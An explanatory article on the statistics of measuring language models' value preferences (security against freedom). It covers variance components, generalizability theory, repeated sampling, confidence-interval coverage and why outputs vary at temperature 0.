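# Sources of variance in measurements of AI values: real differences, noise, scenarios and sessions

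## What goes into a model's value score

A value test for a language model is a set of questions in which good things compete, such as safety and freedom or loyalty and fairness. Researchers turn the answers into a value score, a number that summarises how strongly the model favours a given value, and compare models by their scores. If one model sides with security in 70 per cent of the questions and another in 60 per cent, the gap may reflect a lasting difference between them. It may also come from chance variation in the answers, the particular scenarios in the test, or the day, host or conversation in which the test ran. Psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, has long had tools for separating these sources, but few people who test models for values use them. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) reviewed fourteen existing instruments and found repeatability statistics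 in only three.

### What counts as measuring a value

A model's "values" need not resemble a person's. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines a psychological construct in a model as a systematic pattern of responses and makes no claim about an inner state behind it. In that sense, a model favours security if it keeps picking the secure option. Many tests take their list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who named ten. Two of them, Security and Self-Direction, conflict in many public questions. Security covers the safety and stability of society, of relationships and of oneself, while Self-Direction (freedom, for short) covers independent thought and the freedom to choose.

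The most familiar instrument is the questionnaire. Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire describes people and asks respondents how well each description fits them, on a scale from 1 to 6. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) reproduces some of the items, including one about a person who wants a country that is "secure and stable" and another about a person who wants to form views independently. *AI and My Values* (2026) explains the usual score, which is the respondent's mean rating of a value's items minus the same respondent's mean rating of all items. Someone who rates three security items 5, 6 and 4, and who averages 4.2 over the whole questionnaire, scores 5 − 4.2 = +0.8 on security. The subtraction corrects for a tendency to rate everything high. A model's ratings can also depend on the order of the scale, so *Human Psychometric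 Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) presented the scale once from high to low and once from low to high, and averaged the two ratings.

A forced-choice item describes a situation and offers two actions that serve different values. Both are defensible, so there is no answer key. A model's score on the Didenko test's 224 forced-choice items is the share of its answers that fall on one chosen side.

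Free text comes closest to ordinary use. The model writes an answer without being given options, and a scorer (a person, a rule or another model) decides which values the answer expresses. *Values in the Wild* (2025) used a language model as the scorer, instructing it to read a conversation and list the values the assistant had shown, or to write "none".

These instruments agree only partly. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) presented the same 5,144 situations to 35 model configurations (a model together with its settings) as ratings, forced choices and requests for free text. It then ranked Schwartz's ten values for each configuration in each format. On a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, the median agreement across the 17 configurations with complete data was .73 between ratings and choices, .50 between choices and free text, and .43 between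 ratings and free text. A score therefore depends on both the model and the instrument, and comparing models makes sense only when they are scored with the same instrument.

### From answers to a win rate

When a test pits many values against one another, the natural score is the win rate:

win rate of a value = scenarios in which the model chose that value ÷ all scenarios in which that value was an option

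Lee (2026), in *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, measured win rates for ten values in eight models. The ten values make 45 pairs, and Lee combined each pair with seven professional domains, three levels of severity, three deadlines and five variants, giving 14,175 scenarios per model. Each value appears in 9 of the 45 pairs and so in 2,835 scenarios. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, had a win rate of 77.7 per cent for Security, or roughly 2,200 wins, and 64.3 per cent for Self-Direction. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano had a win rate of 97.0 per cent for Security.

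Every choice has one winner and one loser, so a model's ten win rates must average 50 per cent. If the rate for Security rises, at least one other must fall. The same is true of ratings once the tester subtracts the respondent's overall mean. Both scores describe a model's priorities among values, but do not show whether it holds all of them strongly or all of them weakly.

Some researchers prefer Elo ratings, which come from chess and give more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a procedure in which each choice counts as a win for every value supporting the chosen action and a loss for every value supporting the rejected one. This suits dilemmas with several values on each side. When a dilemma only sets security against freedom, the share of answers favoring security is enough.

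### Variance, and two theories of error

Variance measures how far a set of numbers spreads around its mean. If three models choose security in 50, 60 and 70 per cent of scenarios, the mean is 60 and the deviations from it are −10, 0 and +10. The squared deviations are 100, 0 and 100. Dividing their sum by one less than the number of models gives a variance of 200 ÷ 2 = 100. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which here is 10 points.

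Statisticians use variance, despite its squared units, because the variances of unrelated sources add. If real differences between models have a variance of 60, and errors unrelated to them have a variance of 40, the scores have a variance of 100. Standard deviations don't add this way (7.7 and 6.3 sum to 14, but the standard deviation of the scores is 10). Because variances add, we can calculate what share of the total comes from each source. The share that comes from real differences between the things measured, here 60 out of 100, is the reliability of the scores.

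Classical test theory, the older of the two frameworks for this, writes a score as

X = T + E

where T is the true score, the average over endlessly many repetitions of the test, and E is error. It has only one error term. A tester who learns that error accounts for 40 of the 100 points still doesn't know whether to ask each question more often, write more scenarios or come back next week. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues set out in a book of 1972, splits the error by source. NCME's *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a training module, puts the change in one line:

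X = T + E₁ + E₂ + …

Each error term belongs to a facet (a condition of testing that could have been different) or to a combination of facets. Classical theory assumes that alternative versions of a test are interchangeable, equally hard and equally precise, while the newer generalizability theory assumes only that they are a random sample from the same pool.

### The sources in a single answer

In this example with invented figures, a tester compares two models, A and B, on two scenarios. One is about body searches at airports and the other is about a quarantine order. The tester puts each scenario to each model many times and records how often the model sides with security.

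| | Airport searches | Quarantine | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Model B | 70% | 60% | 65% |
| Mean | 80% | 60% | 70% |

Both models favour security more in the airport search scenario, where their column mean is ten points above the overall mean of 70. This is a scenario effect, a shift that a scenario causes in all models alike. Model A's own mean is five points above the overall mean. With both shifts added to the overall mean, A should score 85 on airport searches, but it scores 90. The extra five points are a model-by-scenario interaction, a shift that a scenario causes in one model and not in others. The ten-point gap between A and B is the average of a twenty-point gap in one scenario and no gap in the other. If the gap disappeared with an equally good new set of scenarios, it was a scenario artifact. The real difference is the gap that remains after averaging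 over all the scenarios, wordings and sessions one wants to draw conclusions about.

Noise is the variation between answers to an identical prompt in the same session. It arises because a model usually picks each next word at random, weighted by probability. A session is one administration of the test under one set of serving conditions and prior context. A new day, a new host or a new conversation can each start a new session, and their effects may differ. Prior context is the easiest to control. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) cleared the conversation between scenarios so that earlier answers could not affect later ones.

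Put together, these sources give an equation for one answer. Let m stand for the model, s for the scenario, t for the session and r for the repeat, and let Y be 1 if the model chooses security and 0 if it chooses freedom:

Yₘₛₜᵣ = μ + νₘ + νₛ + νₜ + νₘₛ + νₘₜ + νₛₜ + νₘₛₜ + εₘₛₜᵣ

| Term | Symbol | Example for security against freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mean | μ | How often models choose security, across all models, scenarios and sessions |
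| Model | νₘ | This model chooses security more often than the average model, whatever the scenario or session |
| Scenario | νₛ | A bomb threat moves every model towards security |
| Session | νₜ | A conversation that opens with news of an attack moves every model towards security on every scenario |
| Model-by-scenario | νₘₛ | This model leans towards freedom in medical cases, and the others do not |
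| Model-by-session | νₘₜ | A host changes how it runs this model, and this model's answers shift |
| Scenario-by-session | νₛₜ | The news of an attack shifts all models on airport searches but not on school rules |
| Three-way interaction | νₘₛₜ | The news shifts this model alone, and on airport searches alone |
| Noise | εₘₛₜᵣ | In one session, the same prompt gets "security" four times and "freedom" once |

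Each term after the overall mean has a variance component, which is the part of the total variance in answers due to that source. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) builds its equation for a single model output the same way, but with terms for prompt wording and temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model samples its words) in place of sessions.

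For a yes-or-no answer, the terms before the noise term add up to a probability, and the noise is the answer, scored 1 or 0, minus that probability. If the probability of choosing security over freedom is 0.8, an answer for security leaves a noise of +0.2 and an answer for freedom leaves −0.8. A sum of effects could also be above 1 or below 0, so the Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* adds the effects as log-odds, a scale without limits, and then converts the total to a probability.

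Subtracting one model's answer from another's cancels the overall mean, the scenario effect, the session effect and the scenario-by-session term, which are the same for both models. Only terms with an m in them can create a gap, and just one of those is the real difference between the models. Separating that difference from the other terms takes more than one run of the test. Didenko and colleagues saw something like this cancelling in their data. Changes of role, topic, language and temperature moved scores by more than 20 per cent of the scale in places, yet the order of the models stayed more consistent than chance would predict under all of them. That is a weak standard, and models next to each other in the ranking may still swap places.

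Scenario effects cancel out only if both models face the same scenarios. In Lee's study, each model wrote its own dilemmas to a fixed specification, so part of the distance between Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano may come from differences between their dilemmas.

### Form and scorer

The equation has no term for wording or for the scorer, though both affect scores. A form effect is a shift caused by wording, option order or answer format when the question's content stays the same. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes how Oh and Demberg reversed many of a model's moral preferences by changing the option labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

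A test that uses a single format cannot show such an effect, which is instead counted in some other term. In their main run, Didenko and colleagues kept the options in a fixed order, and the side that counts towards the score came second in 129 of the 141 items where they could identify it. A model that tends to pick the second option would score higher for that reason alone, and the surplus would be counted in the model term, where it would look like a value. Didenko and colleagues acknowledge the risk. A pilot had shown no substantial order effect, but its details are lost. The NCME module uses the name "the problem of one" for the general case, in which a facet has only one condition and its effect can't be separated from the others.

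Scorers of free text raise the same difficulty. Chetvergov and colleagues ran five automatic scorers over the same answers. One found no values in almost half of the answers, while another found at least one in 97 per cent. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven language models scored the same texts on qualities other than Schwartz's values, and differences between the texts accounted for only 34.4 per cent of the variation in scores on average. A tester could add separate terms for form and scorer to the equation, but with five factors it would have 31 effects plus noise. In practice, people vary the factors they suspect affect the score and hold the others constant.

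### Real over what range?

Whether a difference is real depends on the range of conditions a claim is meant to cover, which generalizability theory calls the universe of generalization. In Lee's results for Claude Haiku 4.5, Security had a higher win rate than Self-Direction in defence scenarios (84.4 against 43.7 per cent) but a lower one in healthcare (68.4 against 72.8). These are win rates against all nine rival values, so they don't show how the two compared head to head. Differences between models also vary by domain. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was ahead of Claude Haiku 4.5 on Self-Direction by 12.6 points over all domains and by 30.4 in defence. The 30.4-point gap is the real difference for someone choosing a model for military planning, but most of it is a model-by-scenario interaction for someone describing the two models in general.

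The choice also changes the calculation. NCME gives the example of a writing exam with three essay topics and two raters. If the topics stand for all the topics an examiner might have set, real differences between pupils have a variance of .25 and the errors that disturb their ranking have a variance of .09, so the real share is .25 ÷ .34, or 74 per cent. If the examiner cares only about those three topics, a pupil's knack for a particular topic counts as a real difference instead of error. Its variance of .05 is added to the .25, and the real share for the same essays and marks becomes .30 ÷ .34, or 88 per cent.

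A tester must therefore state the range for each facet before computing anything. Messing treats test items and prompt wordings as random, meaning that they are draws from a larger pool that the result should cover. He treats temperature and the choice of scoring model as fixed, because analysts choose those on purpose. For a claim about security and freedom in general, the tester should treat both scenarios and sessions as random. A narrower claim is acceptable and easier to support, as long as the tester doesn't widen it afterwards.

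None of this shows whether the score measures a value. A measurement is reliable if it repeats, and valid if it means what its users take it to mean. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but wrong. Lin treats validity as an argument for one particular reading of the scores, which needs evidence beyond their stability. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot in which a language model scored twenty responses twice and gave identical scores both times. Its reliability coefficient was therefore 1.000, and would have been the same however badly it had judged the responses.

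## Why one test run cannot separate the sources

A tester gives models A and B the same 40 forced-choice scenarios, each setting security against freedom. Each model answers each scenario once.

| | Chose security | Chose freedom | Score for security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| Model B | 24 | 16 | 60% |

The gap is 15 points. A may favour security more than B, but noise, the choice of scenarios or the session could each have produced this table without any lasting difference between the models.

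### Four ways to get the same table

If the difference is real, the test measured both models correctly, and A would choose security 75 per cent of the time and B 60 per cent over all the scenarios and sessions the tester might have used.

Noise could do the same. Imagine that the two models are identical and that each picks security with a probability of 67.5 per cent in every scenario, which is the pooled rate (54 of the 80 answers). A single answer, scored 1 or 0, then has a variance of 0.675 × 0.325 = 0.219. The mean of 40 independent answers has a fortieth of that variance, and the gap between two such means has twice the variance of one mean, because both models contribute error. The square root gives the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the gap:

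√(2 × 0.219 ÷ 40) = 0.105, or 10.5 points

So the observed gap is 15 ÷ 10.5 = 1.4 standard errors, and researchers usually want about two before they rule out chance. Two identical models would differ by at least 15 points in roughly one test out of five.

Now take chance away altogether. If both models are fully deterministic, each gives the same 40 answers however often the tester asks, and noise is zero. The answers might break down like this:

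| Subject | Scenarios | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and terrorism | 18 | Security | Security |
| Medicine | 12 | Security | Freedom |
| Surveillance | 6 | Freedom | Security |
| Public speech | 4 | Freedom | Freedom |

Model A leans towards security in medical scenarios and Model B leans towards it in surveillance scenarios, and the test happens to contain twice as many medical scenarios. If it had nine of each, both models would score 27 out of 40. So if the tester wants to draw conclusions about a range of scenarios in which the two subjects are equally common, the 15-point gap is an artifact of the scenario selection.

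A tester can't detect this from the spread of the answers. The difference between the models is +1 in twelve scenarios, −1 in six and 0 in the other 22. The standard error is the standard deviation of those differences divided by the square root of 40, which comes to 10.5 points, the same as for pure noise. Even someone who reads every answer can't tell from a single run which of the two produced the gap.

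A session effect is just as hard to see. Perhaps both models normally choose security in 30 of these 40 scenarios, but B drops to 24 in this test. B's host may have changed its settings before the test, or B's conversation may have opened with a complaint about police powers. *InfiCoEvalChain* (2026) similarly splits the variance of a test score into the average run-to-run variance within a single configuration of hardware and software, and the variance between the averages of different configurations. A single run can't measure either part, and repeated runs on one configuration measure only the run-to-run part.

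### One equation with four unknowns

The possible causes add up to the gap:

observed gap = R + S + T + E = 15 points

R is the real difference, νₐ − ν_b in the notation of the earlier equation. S is the scenario artifact, the difference between the two models' model-by-scenario terms, averaged over these 40 scenarios. T is the session effect on the gap, the difference between their model-by-session terms plus the average difference between their three-way terms. E is the average difference in noise. Shifts that affect both models equally cancel out.

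In each of the four stories one term is 15 and the others are zero, but mixtures fit equally well. The terms could be 6, 4, 2 and 3, or −5, 10, 4 and 6, which would mean B has the stronger lasting preference for security. One observed number can't determine four unknowns, and statisticians say that such terms are not identified. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, makes the same point about tests in which a language model acts as judge. With one run, the three-way interaction between system, question and judge is "not separately identified" from noise, so the noise can't be estimated from that run. Anand therefore ran every judgment three times. In Anand's audit of papers that compare systems this way, only about one in five stated whether the evaluation was repeated.

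To isolate one term, the tester changes the condition it depends on and holds the other conditions fixed. For example, if the tester asks the same prompts again in the same session, R, S and T stay the same, so any change in the gap must come from E.

| Design feature | What the tester holds fixed | Source it identifies | What stays mixed without the other repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt again | Scenario, wording, session | Noise | Real difference, scenario artifact, form effect, session effect |
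| New scenarios | Format, session | Scenario artifact | Real difference, session effect, any form effect common to all scenarios |
| New wordings | Content of the scenario, session | Form effect | Real difference, scenario artifact, session effect |
| New sessions | Scenario, wording | Session effect | Real difference, scenario artifact, form effect |

No single row identifies the real difference. That takes all four repetitions together.

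The last three rows also depend on the first. Say the tester runs the same 40 prompts the next day and finds a gap of 5 points instead of 15. If noise alone gives each gap a standard error of 10.5 points, the change between the two gaps has a standard error of 10.5 × √2 = 14.8 points, so noise could easily produce a 10-point change that looks like a session effect. The tester needs repeats within each session to know how much change to expect from noise.

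Changing two conditions at once doesn't separate their effects either. Running new scenarios on a new day changes S and T together, so the old scenarios also have to be run that day. Both models also have to be tested under every condition. If A is tested on Monday and B on Tuesday, a shift that would have affected both models equally no longer cancels out.

The equation has no separate term for wording, although the table lists it, because a test with one wording per scenario counts the effect of wording as part of S (for a phrase in one scenario) or R (for a layout common to all 40). Psychologists therefore treat test-retest reliability (agreement between two administrations of the same test) and parallel-forms reliability (agreement between differently worded versions) as separate requirements. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin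 (2026) asks researchers to establish both before describing a model's psychological traits.

The two can come apart in practice. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models either a sure number of tokens or an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. They varied the sure amount from 5 to 15, asked each version 50 times, and estimated the amount at which a model was indifferent between the two options. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the estimate had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens over repeats of the same prompt. Reversing the order of the options moved it by 0.95 tokens. Putting all eleven questions in one context instead of asking them separately, which is a change of prior context as much as of form, moved it by 1.46. Repeating one prompt would have missed both shifts. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the more stable model, but these figures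 are spreads, so a larger one means less stability.)

The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and two other recent models barely changed under any of these variations. Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are steadier because they are more likely to calculate the bet's expected value. No such calculation is available when security conflicts with freedom, so this steadiness may not carry over to a value test.

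### Why more scenarios do not cure the problem

A larger test reduces two of the four terms, noise and the choice of scenarios. With 4,000 scenarios instead of 40, their combined standard error falls from 10.5 points to about 1, provided the new scenarios are a fair sample of the intended range. If they all come from one template with the same slant, the scenario artifact may remain despite the larger sample.

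Adding scenarios doesn't shrink the session effect. If each model's overall rate varies from session to session with a standard deviation of 5 points, the gap between two models varies with a standard deviation of √(25 + 25) = 7.1 points, whether the test has 40 scenarios or 4,000. With 4,000, the tester would report an error of about 1 point when the true figure was about 7. Adding scenarios also wouldn't remove the effect of a tendency to pick the second option if every new scenario used the same layout.

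Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, worked out this limit for tests in which models use software to complete multi-step tasks. The score in these tests depends on both the model and its scaffold, the program that gives it tools and carries out its actions. Adding tasks averages out the model-by-task interaction, but only adding scaffolds averages out the model-by-scaffold interaction. Nine of the benchmarks they analysed had results from only two or three scaffolds each. For those nine, even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking by at most 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1. These benchmarks measure ability, not values, but the same algebra applies when sessions replace scaffolds.

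Using only one judge puts a similar ceiling on reliability. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, Anand found that two judges with 30 questions gave the same reliability (0.75) as one judge with 77. With one judge, no number of questions was enough to reach 0.80. The ceiling depends heavily on the scoring method. It applied when judges gave each answer a mark, but it nearly disappeared in a smaller experiment where they picked the better of two answers.

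Repeating the same prompts many times can make a gap between models look more certain than it is. If the tester asks each of the 40 scenarios 25 times, each model gives 1,000 answers. A formula that treats them as independent gives a standard error of 2.1 points, so the 15-point gap appears to be about seven standard errors. But for the deterministic models above, the 24 extra copies of each answer add no information, and a balanced set of scenarios would still erase the gap. Lin lists this mistake, known as pseudoreplication, among the common failures in research on language models. Extra runs often add little even when answers vary. On a programming test, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) estimated that repeats of the same task share 59 to 95 per cent of the variance, depending on the model. Even unlimited repetition could therefore remove only the other 5 to 41 per cent.

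### Confidence intervals that get worse with more data

Researchers usually report uncertainty as a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that should capture the true value in 95 studies out of 100. The method's coverage is the proportion of studies in which the range does capture it. Messing simulated how coverage changes when a study ignores some of its sources of variance.

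He based the simulation on data in which language models judged the ideology of texts on a scale from 1 to 5. He defined the true value as the average over all prompt wordings, judges and temperatures. He compared five ways of collecting and analysing the data at seven sizes, from 20 to 2,000 items, and simulated 1,000 studies for each combination.

| What the simulated study varied | What its interval left out | Coverage |
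|---|---|---|
| Items only, with one wording, judge and temperature | Wording, judge, temperature and their interactions | 45% at 20 items, falling to 5% at 2,000 |
| Items and three wordings | Judge, temperature and the interactions | About 52% |
| Items, three wordings and three judges | Temperature and the interactions | About 84% |
| Items and three of each | The interactions | About 95% |
| Items and three of each, with the interactions in the analysis | Nothing | About 95% |

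The first row describes ordinary practice, in which the interval misses the true value more often as the study grows. With the variances Messing used, the study's single choice of wording, judge and temperature typically shifts the estimate away from the true value by a little over 0.2 points. At 20 items, the interval extends about 0.15 points on each side of the estimate, so it still captures the true value nearly half the time. At 2,000 items, it extends only about 0.015 points, which is far too narrow to reach the true value because the error is as large as before.

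Other tests may give different percentages. Messing rescaled the variances for wording, judge and temperature to similar sizes so that each would produce a visible step. In the original data, wording accounted for nearly all of their combined variance. His results on real data vary more. Ordinary intervals had 49 per cent coverage for the ideology ratings and 80 per cent for judgments of safety, while the full method had 93 per cent for both. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, ordinary intervals also had 93 per cent coverage, because wording had little effect on two of the three models.

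The simulation also covers only a single score, not the gap between two models. Intervals for a gap may be more reliable, because shifts shared by both models cancel. But adding items doesn't shrink a shift that affects one model more than the other.

### The objection from temperature 0

Repeating a test is still useful at temperature 0. At that setting a model always picks the most probable next word, so in principle it gives the same answer every time, but this removes only E. The deterministic models above had no noise, and their 15-point gap could still have come from too many medical scenarios, the session or the wording.

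In practice, E does not quite reach zero either. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports that repeated runs of the same wording at this setting differed in correctness in 0.2 to 4.9 per cent of cases. Answers to different wordings of the same question disagreed more often.

Temperature 0 also changes what the test measures. As Messing points out, the model still assigns probabilities to several possible words, but the setting hides them. Suppose a scenario calls for a one-word answer, and A has a 52 per cent probability of answering "security" while B has 48 per cent. Over many runs at an ordinary temperature, the models would differ by about four percentage points. At temperature 0, A answers "security" every time and B never does, so the measured gap is 100 points, the largest possible.

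## Measuring random noise by repeating the same prompt

At an ordinary temperature, a model has some probability of siding with security in each scenario, and a single answer shows only which side it took that time. By repeating the prompt under identical conditions, a tester can estimate that probability and how much single answers vary around it. This variation is the noise, and its variance for one scenario is the within-item variance.

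### The procedure

1. Freeze the prompt to the last character, including the order of the options, the instruction on how to answer and any system prompt (standing instructions placed before the question).
2. Choose an exact, dated version of the model and fix its temperature and other settings. Lin recommends the API, the interface through which programs call a model, because a chat website may add memory or custom instructions and usually doesn't let the user choose a version.
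3. Start a fresh context for every repeat, so that the model can't see its earlier answers.
4. Collect the repeats within a short window, since providers sometimes update models without notice. It helps to go through all the scenarios once with both models and then start again, so that a change halfway through doesn't fall on only some of the scenarios.
5. Save every raw answer with its date and time, compute the variance of the answers to each scenario, and average those variances over the scenarios.

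Lin suggests anywhere from 5 to 100 runs, depending on how much the answers vary. If a model answers a scenario K times and chooses security in a share p̂ of them, the estimate of the within-item variance is

p̂(1 − p̂) × K ÷ (K − 1)

For four "security" answers out of five, this gives 0.8 × 0.2 × 5 ÷ 4 = 0.20. The factor 5 ÷ 4 is needed because answers lie closer to their own observed average than to the model's true probability, which would otherwise make the estimate too small. With one answer, the formula becomes 0 ÷ 0, so a single run is not enough to measure noise. With two answers per scenario, the average variance over all scenarios is half the share of scenarios in which the answers differ. If a model changes its answer in 12 of 40 scenarios, or 30 per cent, its within-item variance is about 0.15.

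### From one answer to an average

Score an answer 1 for security and 0 for freedom, and let p be the probability of security. The mean score is p. An answer for security lies 1 − p above the mean and occurs with probability p, while an answer for freedom lies p below it and occurs with probability 1 − p. The variance is the average squared deviation:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The variance is largest, at 0.25, when the model splits evenly between the two answers. It falls to 0.16 when p is 0.8, 0.0475 when p is 0.95, and zero when the model always gives the same answer.

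Averaging K independent repeats divides this variance by K. Averaging over N scenarios divides it again by N, so the noise variance of a model's score is the average within-item variance divided by N × K. The table shows the standard error of the gap between two models' scores from noise alone, assuming a within-item variance of 0.16 in both models.

| Repeats per scenario | 40 scenarios | 200 scenarios |
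|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.9 points | 4.0 points |
| 5 | 4.0 points | 1.8 points |
| 20 | 2.0 points | 0.9 points |

With 200 answers per model, asking 40 scenarios five times each leaves as much random noise as asking 200 scenarios once each, but using 200 scenarios also reduces the error from the choice of scenarios.

### Prediction variance and data variance

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives names to these two kinds of error. Prediction variance comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Data variance comes from its underlying rate differing from question to question, so that another sample of questions would give another score. The two add up:

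total variance = data variance + prediction variance

For yes-or-no answers, the prediction variance is the mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the questions, and the data variance is the mean of (pᵢ − p̄)², where pᵢ is the model's rate of yes answers on question i and p̄ is its overall rate. The two variances always add up to p̄(1 − p̄).

Suppose two hypothetical models, C and D, both choose security 75 per cent of the time. Model C chooses it with probability 0.9 in half the scenarios and 0.6 in the other half. Model D always chooses it in three-quarters of the scenarios and never in the rest.

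| | Prediction variance | Data variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 0.165 | 0.0225 | 0.1875 |
| Model D | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |

In a single run the two look alike. Repeats would make C's score much more precise and do nothing for D's.

To estimate data variance, the tester has to subtract the leftover noise, which is estimated as the prediction variance divided by K, the number of repeats. With five repeats, the observed rates for model C would have a variance of 0.0225 + 0.165 ÷ 5 = 0.0555, more than twice the true data variance. Wang tested this correction with five answers per question on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Without it, the estimates for pairs of models were typically off by about 70 per cent, even when Wang resampled the questions to make a set of 2,000.

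Another mistake is to run the whole test five times and estimate the noise only from the spread of the five total scores. Five numbers are too few to estimate a variance well. In Wang's simulated test of 100 questions, an estimate based on the totals had about 500 times the variance of an estimate based on the individual answers.

Wang then measured both kinds of variance in the gaps between more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most tests, the total variance of the difference between two models' answers was close to p(1 − p), where p is one model's accuracy. Prediction noise was usually the larger part at temperatures between 0.7 and 1, so averaging over repeats made the comparisons much more precise. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, this reduced the smallest statistically significant gap from about 8 points to between 2 and 4.

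All of this evidence comes from tests with right answers, as Wang acknowledges. Models of similar ability tend to fail on the same questions, which keeps the data variance of the difference between their scores small. On prompts where security conflicts with freedom, two models may lean in different directions on different subjects, which would make most of the variance data variance. Anyone testing values should measure how much of the variance is data variance before spending money on repeats.

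### Temperature and sampling

Most noise is deliberate, because the software picks each word at random. A language model gives every possible next word a score, and the software divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. Suppose a scenario calls for a one-word answer and the odds of "security" over "freedom" are 4 to 1 at temperature 1. The probability of "security", p, is then 0.8, and the variance, p(1 − p), is 0.16. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 16 to 1, which gives a probability of 0.94 and a variance of 0.055. Doubling it reduces the odds to 2 to 1 and raises the variance to 0.22. If the model reasons before it answers, the software also samples every word of the reasoning, and p is the probability that the reasoning leads to the answer "security".

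Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the number of repeats needed. In Miller's example, a model's probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At the original temperature, the prediction variance is 1/6 and the data variance is 1/12. At temperature 0, every probability becomes 0 or 1, so the prediction variance disappears, but the data variance rises to 1/4. The total is unchanged, and repeats can't reduce any of it. Lowering the temperature can also shift the average. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the mean score rises from 67 to 75 per cent at temperature 0. Wang saw a similar trade-off on a test of code comprehension, where prediction noise dominated at temperature 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, with about the same total.

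Keeping the temperature unchanged and repeating the prompt works better. In Miller's first example, two answers per question cut the total variance of the score by a third, and four cut it by half. No number of answers could cut it by more than two-thirds. When the answer is a single word and the provider reveals the model's probabilities, the tester can use those directly and avoid sampling noise entirely. This doesn't work for a model that reasons before answering.

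### Why answers vary at temperature 0

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains the main reason noise remains at temperature 0.

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model performs an enormous number of such additions for every word.

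The order of addition can change from one request to the next because the size of the batch changes. A server handles requests from many users together, and the programs that do the arithmetic (known as kernels) divide up the work according to how many requests there are. In a large batch, one processor inside the graphics chip (GPU) can add up all the numbers for one request. In a small batch, some processors would sit idle, so the kernel may split a single sum among several of them and combine the parts, which changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, which a tester can neither see nor control. He ruled out another common explanation, that the GPU's parallel processors finish in a different order each time, by showing that the same GPU returned exactly the same result when given the same multiplication a thousand times.

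The resulting differences are tiny, and the most likely word usually stays the same. But when two words are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can reverse their order, and everything the model writes afterwards follows from a different word. He asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". With kernels that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the fixed order raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds, even after some tuning.

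Hardware also affects the results. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran four models at temperature 0 on twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the twelve combinations. With 32-bit numbers, which carry more digits, the standard deviation was zero. The two models that didn't write long reasoning varied by less than 2 points on the same contest. Rounding therefore has fewer chances to change the answer in a value test that asks only for "A" or "B" than in one where the model reasons before choosing. If the hardware changes from one day to the next, its effect counts as a difference between sessions, not as noise.

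Some software now offers exact repeatability, but a tester can't count on it. The widely used serving programs vLLM and SGLang both have modes that fix the order of addition, but *Vosti* (2026) found that both modes still produced mismatches when the server divided a long prompt differently or reused work from an earlier request. In a test by *LLM-42* (2026), a single request for deterministic output slowed every request in the batch, and total output fell by 56 per cent.

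Some models vary much more than others at temperature 0. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) had four models judge which of two answers was better and repeated the judgments with fixed model versions. The share of verdicts that changed ranged from 0.13 per cent for Anthropic's Haiku to between 5 and 10 per cent for its Sonnet 4.5, and it reached about 40 per cent on close calls. A tester who measures noise in one model can't assume the same figure for another.

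### Steady averages, unsteady answers

An average score can stay nearly the same while many of the judgments behind it change. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) shows this with Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which one model judges the answers of others. Yorke used the same 500 prompts and the same two models' answers each time, and had a fixed version of GPT-4.1 judge each pair of answers three times on the same day at temperature 0. The overall scores were 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50 out of 100, but between any two runs the outcome (win, tie or loss) changed for an average of 21.2 per cent of the prompts.

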